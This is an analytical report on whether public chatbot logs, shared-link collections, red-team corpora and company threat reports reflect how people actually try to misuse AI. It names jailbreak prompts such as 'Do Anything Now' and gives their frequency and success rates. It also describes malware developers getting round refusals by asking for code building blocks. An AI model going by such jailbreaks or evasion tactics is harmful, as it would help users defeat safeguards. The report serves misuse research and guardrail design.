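# Do logged chatbot conversations represent how people actually try to misuse AI?

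## The question and the sources that could answer it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to answer what users type. Most people use chatbots for ordinary work. Some try to get help with fraud, malicious software, weapons or sexual material that the chatbot's provider forbids. Providers try to stop them with guardrails, which in this report means anything trained to stop misuse. A guardrail may be the model's own tendency to refuse certain requests, or a separate classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that checks prompts, answers or whole accounts.

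A team that trains a guardrail on examples has to collect harmful requests, decide how many of each kind to include, and add harmless requests for contrast. The team would naturally want to collect requests that people actually make, but its sources give conflicting evidence about what those requests are.

Two of these sources give very different pictures of misuse. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, published a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations that the developer of Claude had shut down, covers seven kinds of harm, none of which is sexual content: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training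 another model on Claude's answers). A team that trained a misuse classifier only on the first source would end up with something close to a pornography filter, while relying only on the second would teach them very little about the requests most often flagged in public logs.

### Where the examples come from

Opt-in logs hold chats that people agreed to let researchers record, usually in return for free access to a model. Two examples are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a public site where visitors tried out and compared models in 2023. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind but warns that it is not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users.

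Other chats became public without any such agreement. Some chatbots let users create a link to a conversation, and researchers have collected these links into shared-link logs such as *ShareChat* (2025). Leaks and thefts have exposed more chats, whose writers expected no one else to read them.

AI companies have the full record of conversations with their own chatbots. They can run a classifier over all of it and publish the totals, but they keep the conversations private, so outsiders have to take the companies' categories and thresholds as given.

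Red-team corpora consist of prompts that people or models write to test whether an AI system will do something harmful, so the writers are not trying to do harm themselves. The well-known corpora are small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists 520 prompts in AdvBench, 400 in HarmBench and 313 in StrongREJECT. The prompts also reflect the people who write them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with red-teaming researchers, found that their disciplinary backgrounds shaped how they worked, and that most studies still rely on simplified, single-turn prompts.

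A threat-intelligence report is a company's published account of malicious operations it found and stopped on its service. It describes a few cases in great detail. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Finally, some evidence comes from outside the AI companies, from police, victims, journalists and criminal forums. For *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE drew on records that a worker had smuggled out of a scam centre in Myanmar. Unlike a chat log, this kind of evidence can show what happened to the people the scammers targeted.

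### What counts as a misuse attempt

A misuse attempt is a user's effort to get an AI system to help with something harmful, whether or not the effort succeeds. A refused request for ransomware counts, and so does a granted request for a bland paragraph if the user wants it for a fake investment site. Because logs record what users type but not what they intend, researchers rely on observable substitutes for intent.

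Harmful output is one such substitute. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine. The output is dangerous, but the user wasn't attempting misuse. People can also attempt misuse without getting output that is harmful in itself. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), Russian-speaking malware developers met refusals when they asked for malicious code outright, so they asked for building blocks, which OpenAI believes they assembled elsewhere. OpenAI puts such requests in a "gray zone", along with translating a text or creating a website, because the same words could come from a criminal or from anybody else.

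Rude language is an even worse guide to misuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines hostility towards chatbots in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but a person who swears at a chatbot over a wrong answer is not misusing it, and someone using it to commit fraud has good reason to be polite.

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over the WildChat log. One has categories for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the other for insults, obscenity, threats, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity. Neither has a category for fraud or malware. A request for a scam script could be flagged only if it was also obscene or threatening, so the WildChat figure doesn't measure how many such requests the log contained. The classifiers also flag sexually explicit text, but whether a request for it is an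 attempt at harm depends on what the text depicts and what it is for.

People also ask sensitive questions for legitimate reasons. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. A guardrail that learned to treat any mention of scams as a sign of misuse would flag many people who are trying to protect their money.

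Prevalence, the true share of traffic that consists of misuse attempts, is easy to confuse with the flag rate, the share of messages, chats or accounts that a classifier marks as harmful. In WildChat, one classifier flagged 8.12% of user messages and the other flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. None of these figures is the prevalence of misuse in WildChat, let alone in ChatGPT. To calculate prevalence from a flag rate, a researcher has to know how often the classifier misses misuse and how often it flags harmless use.

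### Messages, accounts and operations

Prevalence also depends on the unit of count, meaning the thing being counted: a message, a conversation, an account or an operation.

Fraud shows how much the measured amount of misuse depends on what is counted. In July 2026 OpenAI described a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that it had banned for running scams. The network used ChatGPT to create fake personas, translate messages to targets, write promotional material and help with daily operations, including internal announcements, according to The Record. Most of this would look harmless to anyone who saw one message at a time. The worker in the Associated Press investigation, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and targeted about 50,000 in a month, using software built on American AI models. If that software had generated just one reply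 per target, a count of messages would include about 50,000 from this worker alone. A count of operations would include the whole scam centre as one, and a count of flagged messages might well include none of its activity.

Counts of flagged messages tend to overstate how many people seek sexual content, because a small number of persistent users can produce many of the messages. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues tracked jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions. A prompt called "Narotica", written to extract explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times each. The more general "Do Anything Now" prompt appeared less often, 2,337 times, but came from 531 users, about two and a half times as many.

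WildChat identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses, so a "user" in the log may not be one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used a later and larger release of the log, removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations before its analysis. The removed addresses averaged over 200 conversations each, compared with about 1.4 for those that remained. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found more than 200,000 transcripts in the same release that probably came from one person running an automated agent. As *RAW* (2026) points out, the public version of LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, so nobody can count its misuse attempts per person.

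Threat-intelligence work usually starts from accounts. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and recorded 13,873 separate actions by them. The study found that the highest-risk actors were not always the most prolific, so neither number measures the damage done.

The unit of analysis also affects how a guardrail is designed. A filter that reads one prompt at a time can catch Narotica, because its text hardly changes, but a request to translate a love letter contains little evidence of misuse. To catch that kind of misuse, a company needs account-level detection, which judges a user by many requests together. OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour for this reason.

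### How selection changes the picture

Every source contains only some of the misuse attempts people make. The capture probability is the chance that a given attempt ends up in a given source, and it varies by type of harm.

WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues concede that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site with registration. But a professional fraudster gains little from a service that asks for permission to publish his chats. Threat reports are selective in other ways. OpenAI learned of the Cambodian network from WhatsApp, so it was more likely to discover that operation than one that left no traces on other companies' platforms. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail about them to classify the techniques. Any one company may also see only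 part of an operation, since malicious actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes.

A short formula gives the effect on the data. Let t_i be the true share of harm i among all misuse attempts, and c_i the capture probability for that harm in some source. Out of N attempts, N·t_i concern harm i, and the source will catch about N·t_i·c_i of them. Divide by everything the source catches, and N cancels. The share of harm i in the source is

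s_i = t_i·c_i / (t_1·c_1 + t_2·c_2 + … + t_n·c_n)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose people make a million misuse attempts, of which 60% are for sexual content, 30% for fraud and 10% for malware. An opt-in log captures 1 in 100 of the sexual requests, 1 in 2,000 of the fraud requests and 1 in 1,000 of the malware requests. A threat report captures 1 in 10,000 of the sexual requests, 1 in 500 of the fraud requests and 1 in 100 of the malware requests.

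| Harm (invented figures) | True share | Attempts in the opt-in log | Share of the log | Attempts in the threat report | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 60% | 6,000 | 96% | 60 | 3.6% |
| Fraud | 30% | 150 | 2.4% | 600 | 36% |
| Malware | 10% | 100 | 1.6% | 1,000 | 60% |

The same million misuse attempts appear almost entirely sexual in the log but mostly malware-related, with some fraud, in the report, even though the labels in both are correct.

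More data of the same kind will not correct the shares. If the log grew tenfold because every capture probability rose tenfold, the shares would stay the same, since only the ratios between the probabilities matter. Pooling the two sources helps only a little. If no attempt appears in both, the pool is 77% sexual content, 9% fraud and 14% malware, which still understates fraud by a factor of three.

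We could recover the true shares if we knew the capture probabilities. We would divide each share in the source by its probability, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For the log, 96 × 100, 2.4 × 2,000 and 1.6 × 1,000 give 9,600, 4,800 and 1,600, which are 60%, 30% and 10% of their total. But the real sources do not come with capture probabilities, and without at least a rough idea of them, the shares in a source are compatible with almost any true mixture. If the probability for some harm is zero, the source contains no cases of that harm to rescale.

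### What "represent" can mean

Whether a source represents real misuse depends on what one wants from it.

In the most demanding sense, a source is representative if each harm makes up the same share of the source as it does of all misuse attempts. Anyone who wants to say which misuse is most common needs these proportions. By the formula, this requires the same capture probability for every harm, which would be a remarkable coincidence in any of the sources above.

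Coverage is a weaker requirement than matching the true shares. A source has it if every kind of attempt appears often enough to learn from, even if their shares are wrong. The invented log gets fraud's share wrong by a factor of more than twelve, but it contains 150 fraud requests, which a team could pick out and give more weight. Coverage is always relative to a particular set of requests, though. Zhao and colleagues tested it by training a small model on each of several chat datasets and measuring how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat did well. This is evidence that WildChat covers what other chat datasets contain, but those datasets may well be missing the same kinds of requests.

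Realistic wording is a separate requirement, because a guardrail trained only on blunt demands for bomb instructions may miss the way people really ask. Opt-in logs have realistic wording almost by definition, at least for the people whose chats they record, but red-team corpora may not. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using two measures of textual similarity. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, and about 0.06 when compared with the real queries. This gap is limited evidence that the benchmarks are unrealistic, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, and good attack prompts ought to differ from that. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers write. Checking this would require a large public corpus of real adversarial traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

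So a source can pass one test and fail another. A red-team corpus may include biological weapons requests that appear in no public log but are written in words no real user would choose. A threat report may cover an entire fraud operation but quote hardly any of its prompts. Tests of finished guardrails have the same problem. Kaur shows that even if a model produces no harmful answers on one set of prompts, we can't put an upper limit on how often it will do so on a different set unless there is some reason to think the two sets are alike.

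## Chat logs that users agreed to share

Researchers outside the AI companies have relied heavily on two opt-in logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, to learn what people type into chatbots. Each came from a free chatbot whose operators kept and published the transcripts. The terms they offered users and the material they removed before publication determine much of what we can learn about misuse from the logs.

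### How the researchers collected the chats

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat at Cornell University, the University of Southern California and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They put two chatbots, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers post AI demonstrations. Visitors could use them for free without an account. The researchers covered the cost and had to suspend the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because of their limited budget.

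Visitors had to accept two notices before they could type anything. The first said that the service might collect their messages, the chatbot's answers, and technical details about their device and connection, and that it might use this data for research and product development, publish it, or share it with third parties. The second, a pop-up, asked them to confirm that they agreed to publication and sharing.

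The server recorded 2,713,695 exchanges between 9 April 2023 and the end of April 2024. The researchers grouped these into 1,054,528 conversations by comparing the earlier messages sent with each request, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and browser details. They sometimes had to loosen the address match because some people's addresses changed mid-chat. They kept 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 addresses. About a quarter of the conversations used GPT-4. Before release, software masked names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links, and the researchers replaced each IP address with a scrambled code, a country and a state.

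*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a log of a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected between April and August 2023 on a site built for comparing models. Visitors could talk to one of 25 models, compare two of their choice, or enter a "battle" between two models whose names the site hid. The researchers published leaderboards to keep people interested. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use, and they neither paid nor registered. Nearly half of the conversations, 490,712, were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the site offered by default.

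The LMSYS team tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, but kept the unsafe ones so that others could study them. The privacy rule probably removed some misuse attempts, because a request to find out where somebody lives is likely to include a name, and a draft phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) may well include a phone number or a link. WildChat masks personal information instead, which would keep such a request but hide its target, making it harder to tell a phishing email from a real letter to a customer.

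### What the moderation classifiers flagged

In WildChat, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages and 5.18% of the chatbot's replies. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12% of user messages and 3.91% of replies. At least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of replies. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic, so the tools disagree this often mainly because each one misses a lot of toxic text.

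The share of flagged replies also depends on the model. In April and May 2023 the classifiers flagged the chatbot's replies more often than the users' messages. After June they flagged the users' messages more often. Zhao and colleagues attribute this change mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update. A measure of misuse based on harmful replies would have fallen sharply that summer, even if users had kept making the same requests.

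In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. The classifier found different categories in the two logs.

| Category | LMSYS-Chat-1M, share of conversations | WildChat, share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 3.40% | 5.93% |
| Harassment | 2.12% | 0.70% |
| Violence | 0.95% | 0.79% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.14% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.05% |

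A turn is one user message with its reply, and one text can fall into several categories. The WildChat figures probably cover messages and replies together, because if sexual content made up 88.51% of flagged user messages, it would account for about 5.4% of all user messages, not 5.93%. The columns use different units, so only the ratios within each column can be compared across datasets. Sexual content is more than eight times as common as harassment in WildChat, but only 1.6 times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

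Part of this difference may come from people testing the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* examines 223 LMSYS messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the hostile phrases on the study's own list. Only 8.1% attacked the chatbot. Most asked it to produce toxic text, and the most common pattern was a template that told the model to say something toxic as a member of some group. A template with a blank for the group looks like something written to test models for prejudice, although the log doesn't show who sent it.

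The true share of harmful conversations could also be higher than 5%. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful messages that the classifier had missed, including a request for advice on how to kill a neighbour and get away with it. They made a small test set from messages that an older version of the classifier had failed to flag. The newer version scored 0.36 on it, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. These messages were chosen to be hard, so the scores don't measure how well the classifier does on ordinary traffic.

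Zheng and colleagues then trained their own moderator on 1,000 flagged messages from each of the five categories, plus some ordinary messages. It did about as well as GPT-4 on the test set. They took equal numbers from each category, so they used the log only for its range of examples and ignored how common each category was, which was sensible given how the log was collected. But the moderator used the same categories as OpenAI's classifier, so it also had none for fraud or malware.

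### Repeated prompts and heavy users

The seven most prominent jailbreaks in WildChat, many of them exact copies of text circulating online, appeared 9,845 times. They came from at most 1,297 IP addresses, or 0.6% of those in the log. Some worked much more often than others. A classifier flagged the replies to 16% of "Do Anything Now" prompts and 71% of "JailMommy" prompts.

These seven jailbreak templates would make up only about 6% of the roughly 160,000 user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat, even if it flagged every copy. Their indirect effect could be larger, since one jailbreak can start a long conversation in which the classifier flags many messages.

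Fiction provides better evidence that heavy users can distort the log. *AI Fiction in the Wild* examines more than 500,000 English conversations from the first WildChat release and finds that over a third involved generating fiction. Erotica was among the most popular kinds, and heavy users dominated the activity. One user returned to the same time-travel story about a news editor in more than 30 conversations. Someone who revised an erotic story in the same way could add dozens of flagged conversations to the log. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many users produced the flagged messages, but since most of these were sexual, heavy users may account for many of them.

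The LMSYS log also contains many duplicates. Among the flagged messages in the English part of the log, 37.4% repeated an earlier flagged message word for word. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts, and 191 of the messages were the same version of "Do Anything Now". The public log has no user identifiers, so those 191 could have come from 191 people who found the same prompt online or from one person who ran a script. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 conversations into 20 topics and found that two of the topics contained many near-identical prompts, which they suspected someone may have submitted in batches with a script.

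Vicuna-33B, a larger version of the site's default model, received far more than its share of flagged requests. Of its 31,111 conversations, 7,083 (23%) included a flagged user message, compared with 3.2% for the default model and 5.0% for GPT-4. Sexual content accounted for 93% of the conversations in which the classifier flagged Vicuna-33B's replies. A few persistent users could have produced this pattern, or the model may have been more widely known for writing erotica.

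WildChat's scrambled addresses at least allow researchers to check for this kind of concentration. An earlier study reported that journalists were using the chatbot to paraphrase existing articles. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool for chat logs, traced all 15 conversations in that study to a single address. It also found a user who apparently worked for an immigration firm and had pasted clients' sensitive information into the chat. A toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag either case.

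### Security questions in WildChat

Researchers have to search the log by topic to find out what it contains besides toxic language. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched a later WildChat release of 3.2 million conversations for prompts about digital security and privacy. The researchers dropped conversations that were flagged as toxic or not in English, and split the rest into single prompts. They then removed duplicates, prompts of more than 7,000 characters and prompts that opened with familiar jailbreak text. Language models identified 14,727 of the remaining 1.7 million prompts, just under 1%, as being about security or privacy. On a test set the researchers labelled by hand, this procedure found 86% of the relevant prompts, and 98% of the prompts it picked were correct.

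Kim and colleagues read 450 of these prompts closely, 50 from each of nine topics. In a third of them, users asked for general knowledge, such as what a covert channel is, or for answers to exam questions. In another 21%, users wanted help with a practical problem, often with appealing a ban from a social media platform. About 12% were about self-defence, and a third of those dealt with fraud. One user wanted to answer a scam email with a reply that would waste the scammer's time. Another 10% were about the chatbot itself, including requests for its secret access keys.

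Only 31 of the 450 prompts, or 6.9%, were harmful or offensive requests. Nine targeted a person, for example by asking how to gather information about a contact without their knowledge. Nine targeted computer systems, and six were attempts to get around a platform's rules. The category is broad enough to include a question about how to open a private browsing window on a computer where the user's employer had disabled it.

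The 6.9% doesn't measure how common misuse is in WildChat, or even among its security prompts, because Kim and colleagues took 50 prompts from every topic, giving rare topics the same weight as common ones. Online harassment and platform rules made up 22% of the sample but only about 3% of the topic labels in the full set. However, the researchers had already removed toxic conversations and many jailbreaks, which probably lowered the figure by taking out some of the most openly malicious requests.

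Even so, the sample shows how much innocent traffic a guardrail would flag if it were triggered by security vocabulary. It also includes prompts that even a careful reader would find hard to classify. One user claimed to be a security consultant and asked for a list of 100 browser exploits to "review and fix". Another wanted to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". The log doesn't show anything else about who these users were.

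### Who came to these sites and who stayed away

Whether a misuse attempt ends up in an opt-in log depends on three things: whether the person visits the site, whether they go ahead with the request after reading the notice, and whether the researchers keep the chat. For harm i, the capture probability is therefore a product:

c_i = v_i · a_i · k_i

Here v_i is the chance that someone with such a request visits, a_i the chance that a visitor goes ahead with it, and k_i the chance that the chat survives redaction and filtering. Because the factors multiply, moderate differences can produce a large distortion. Suppose people who want sexual content are five times as likely as fraudsters to visit, and four times as likely to go ahead once they do. If the researchers keep both kinds of chat equally often, a sexual request will be twenty times as likely as a fraud request to end up in the log.

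The consent notice mainly affects a_i. Someone looking for erotica risks little if a stranger reads an anonymous transcript, but a fraudster's transcripts might contain a victim's details or a script that investigators could recognise. People may behave differently when they know they are being recorded, which *ShareChat* calls observer bias. The claim that the notice keeps criminals away from opt-in logs rests on reasoning about incentives. A direct test would offer the same chatbot with and without the notice and compare the requests.

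The notice doesn't deter everyone. One WildChat user asked how best to hide a small computer holding passwords and cryptocurrency wallets in case the police raided the house. Another asked the chatbot whether it knew their conversations were being recorded.

Free, anonymous access affects v_i because WildChat visitors could break the rules without risking the loss of their own ChatGPT accounts. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in chat logs, warns that collecting data this way may have encouraged people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks to WildChat.

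But anonymity can't fully explain WildChat's high flag rate. The LMSYS site was also free and required no registration, yet OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The gap might come from the models each site offered or from where people heard about the sites. Zhao and colleagues note that users shared the link to WildChat's chatbot on Reddit forums, whose members may be overrepresented as a result.

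They also expected many users from the IT industry because of the Hugging Face address, and Ai2 gives the same warning on the project's website. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 6.7% of opening prompts were about coding and 61.9% asked for writing help or creative writing, so if many users did work in IT, they did not come mainly to write software.

Zheng and colleagues believe that most users of the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which examines both logs, describes the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and the WildChat conversations as closer to people's real needs.

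*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* goes further and calls the LMSYS conversations "evaluation sessions". Part of its evidence is the timing of misuse within conversations. OpenAI's classifier flagged 4.03% of opening messages but 3.25% of later ones. Jailbreaks and other attempts to pressure the model appeared in 1.14% of opening messages and 0.53% of second messages, then rose again to 0.74% by the twelfth. Insults and threats rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% by the twelfth. One would expect this pattern if many people arrived with a prepared jailbreak and others lost their temper as the conversation went on.

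The share of opening messages that the classifier flagged for harassment or hate also varied between models, from 0.20% to 7.03%, and there was still a fifteenfold difference after the researchers removed duplicates. The models cannot have provoked messages sent before their first replies, so the study concludes that some models attracted more hostile users. However, the log doesn't record which conversations were battles, where visitors could not choose the model.

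Testers make the log harder to interpret because their prompts can look exactly like misuse. Someone might ask for bomb-making instructions only to see whether a model will refuse. A classifier would be right to flag that text, but it is not a misuse attempt under the definition used here. Much of the adversarial material in LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore be closer to amateur red-teaming than to attempts at harm.

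### Later releases and missing chats

LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023, so it contains no requests to later models. WildChat's largest public release runs to July 2025 and includes conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o1, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). But this release excludes conversations flagged as toxic.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that this filter removed 1.54 million toxic conversations from a fuller version of the dataset, leaving 3.20 million in the public release. About a third of the chats are therefore missing. That is far above the 10.46% that at least one classifier flagged in the first million conversations, but the 10.46% is a share of user messages, not conversations. If a single flagged message is enough to remove a conversation, the share of conversations removed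 will be higher than the share of messages flagged.

In the formula, the filter makes k_i close to zero for sexual requests that the classifiers recognise, but it keeps most requests for fraud or malware. The same chatbot therefore produced one dataset in which sexual content dominates the flagged messages and another with most of that content removed. A team that trained a guardrail only on the public release would have plenty of ordinary conversations for contrast but few examples of the harm that the classifiers flagged most often.

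The newer data also contains a lot of repetition. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed exact duplicates, conversations already in the first release and everything not in English. That left 1,016,665 conversations, which a further filter for repeated phrasing cut to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. *A paradox of AI fluency* found another large block of near-identical chats, all based on a recipe that went viral in 2023 for writing image-generator prompts.

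User counts are no more reliable. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts over 2.6 million users in the later data, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. Some of these users are probably the same people with new IP addresses. For this reason, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing, linked conversations that seemed to come from one person using several addresses. It also notes that the newest version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked for removal. People who regretted an incriminating chat had good reason to ask, but there is no public record of users' actual reasons.

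### What a plain chat log cannot contain

Despite these problems, WildChat resembles ordinary ChatGPT use closely enough to be a somewhat useful substitute. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut real conversations off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and checked it for misbehaviour such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. When they used recent ChatGPT conversations, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Predictions based on WildChat were weaker but still informative.

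This is good news for outsiders who want to audit a model's behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence about misuse, because the test measures how models respond to a typical mix of conversations, not what users are trying to achieve. The ChatGPT sample also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People who want to hide misuse would have good reason to choose some of these options.

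The lack of coding agents in these datasets matters most for cybercrime. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and act on the results, often for many steps without new instructions. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M record what users typed and what the model wrote back. If someone directs an agent to break into a network, the request may be short and vague, and most of the evidence will be in the commands and their results. Williams and colleagues found this kind of work hard to simulate realistically, even with OpenAI's internal data, because the results of each command depend on files and systems outside the conversation.

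Text logs also omit requests to alter a photograph or clone a voice, and they lack the payment and login records that a company can use to detect misuse at the account level. An automated agent probably produced part of the later WildChat data, but the log records only the text that passed through the chatbot, not what the agent did with the answers.

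## Chats found online, leaked or stolen

Researchers also study chats from share links, leaks, badly configured servers and stolen accounts, none of which involve a research consent notice. If such notices keep serious misuse out of opt-in logs, these chats should contain noticeably more of it.

### How researchers find shared chats

To build *ShareChat*, researchers at Indiana University searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses in the format of share links. An automated browser then opened each page and saved the conversation. They collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. The public release is smaller because it leaves out conversations in languages the researchers' privacy software couldn't handle. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) puts the release at 129,584 conversations.

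*sharetrawl* (2026) is a larger log that builds on this one and grows every week. On 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, and 31% of the links came from the *ShareChat* list. The maintainers found the rest in web archives, records of security scans, code on GitHub, and posts on sites such as Reddit, Bluesky and WeChat. Before each release they run an automatic screen for child-safety material and withhold any conversation the screen rejects or fails to check. In the log, 104,778 conversations are dated to 2026, some based on when the maintainers saved the page, so it is much more recent than the public opt-in logs.

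Collecting chats without a consent form changes the share of messages flagged less than one might expect. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat*, close to the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues found for LMSYS-Chat-1M and about half the rate for WildChat.

The comparison also depends on whether conversations or turns are counted. OpenAI's classifier flagged something in 9.4% of *ShareChat* conversations, compared with about 5% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But *ShareChat* conversations average 4.62 turns, against 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so each one gives the classifier more chances to flag something. The logs also differ in model versions and collection methods; *Signals, Evidence, and Context* gives the same warning about its own comparison with WildChat.

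### The effect of choosing to share

Unlike users of an opt-in log, people who share a link decide to publish a chat only after reading the answer. They have less reason to hold back while typing, but whether they publish a chat depends on how it turned out.

*sharetrawl* warns that "People share what is interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous." Someone who has tricked a chatbot into saying something appalling has a good story to post, but a fraudster who has had one write a convincing phishing email has no such reason to publish it. The probability of capturing professional crime therefore stays low, even though no consent form deters anyone.

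*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a small Korean dataset, shows what a community of enthusiasts chooses to post. It uses 609 screenshots that users had posted on a forum devoted to Luda, a social chatbot that played a female university student and became popular in South Korea in early 2021. For an earlier study, three Korean speakers had labelled the purpose of each conversation. They classed 300 as casual chat with no test in mind, 109 as technical tests, 70 as attempts to get Luda's reaction to social issues, 59 as attempts to "tame" the chatbot or treat it as a sexual object, 51 as hate speech or harassment, and 20 as attempts to extract private information.

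About half of the screenshots showed someone testing or provoking the chatbot. Fans posted the exchanges they found worth sharing, so ordinary conversations with Luda may have contained far less of this behavior.

The dataset can also be used to check how well intent can be inferred from text. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4 each conversation along with the title its poster had chosen, which is more context than a plain log provides. GPT-4 chose the same purpose as the human labellers only 38% of the time, and it often classified what they considered casual conversation as a test. The labellers agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.604 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

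### What the harm labels count

*sharetrawl* uses two language models to label whole conversations. A cheap model reads each conversation and passes on any that look even slightly harmful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then scores these from 0 to 100 and lists the kinds of harm involved. Conversations that score 50 or more are flagged. Of 243,997 conversations scored, 14,998 (6.15%) were flagged.

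| Category | Conversations | Share of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 12,564 | 84% |
| Deception | 6,807 | 45% |
| Defamation | 4,057 | 27% |
| Hate or harassment | 2,424 | 16% |
| Privacy | 2,253 | 15% |
| Sexual | 1,921 | 13% |
| Jailbreak | 1,173 | 8% |
| Illicit activity | 1,099 | 7% |
| Cyber | 483 | 3% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) | 326 | 2% |

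The table leaves out some smaller or unspecific categories, and one conversation can fall into several.

The models judge the whole conversation, including the chatbot's answers, so these figures are not counts of misuse attempts. The models may label a conversation as misinformation when a user asks for a fake news story to spread before an election, but also when a user asks an honest medical question and the chatbot invents a treatment. The published totals don't separate the two cases, so we can't tell how much of the largest category consists of chatbot errors.

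Sexual content makes up 13% of flagged conversations here, compared with almost 90% of flagged user messages in WildChat. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the users, because OpenAI's classifier had no misinformation category when Zhao and colleagues used it and so could not have produced a table like this one from any set of chats.

The maintainers checked whether the cheap model was rejecting too many conversations by giving 2,000 of the rejected ones to the stronger model, which flagged one. At that rate, the cheap model rejected about 76 conversations in the whole log that the stronger model would have flagged. This is good evidence that the first stage works as intended, but it doesn't show whether the stronger model's flags are right, and no human annotators have labelled the conversations.

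The flag rate varies widely between platforms: 10.37% for Grok, 9.20% for Kimi, 8.73% for DeepSeek, 7.31% for Claude, 4.13% for ChatGPT, 3.49% for Gemini and 2.28% for Perplexity. Grok supplies a third of the scored conversations and 55% of the flagged ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many Grok links the maintainers happen to find. If the platform mix matched that of *ShareChat*, where Grok makes up a tenth of conversations, the same rates would give an overall rate of about 4.5%.

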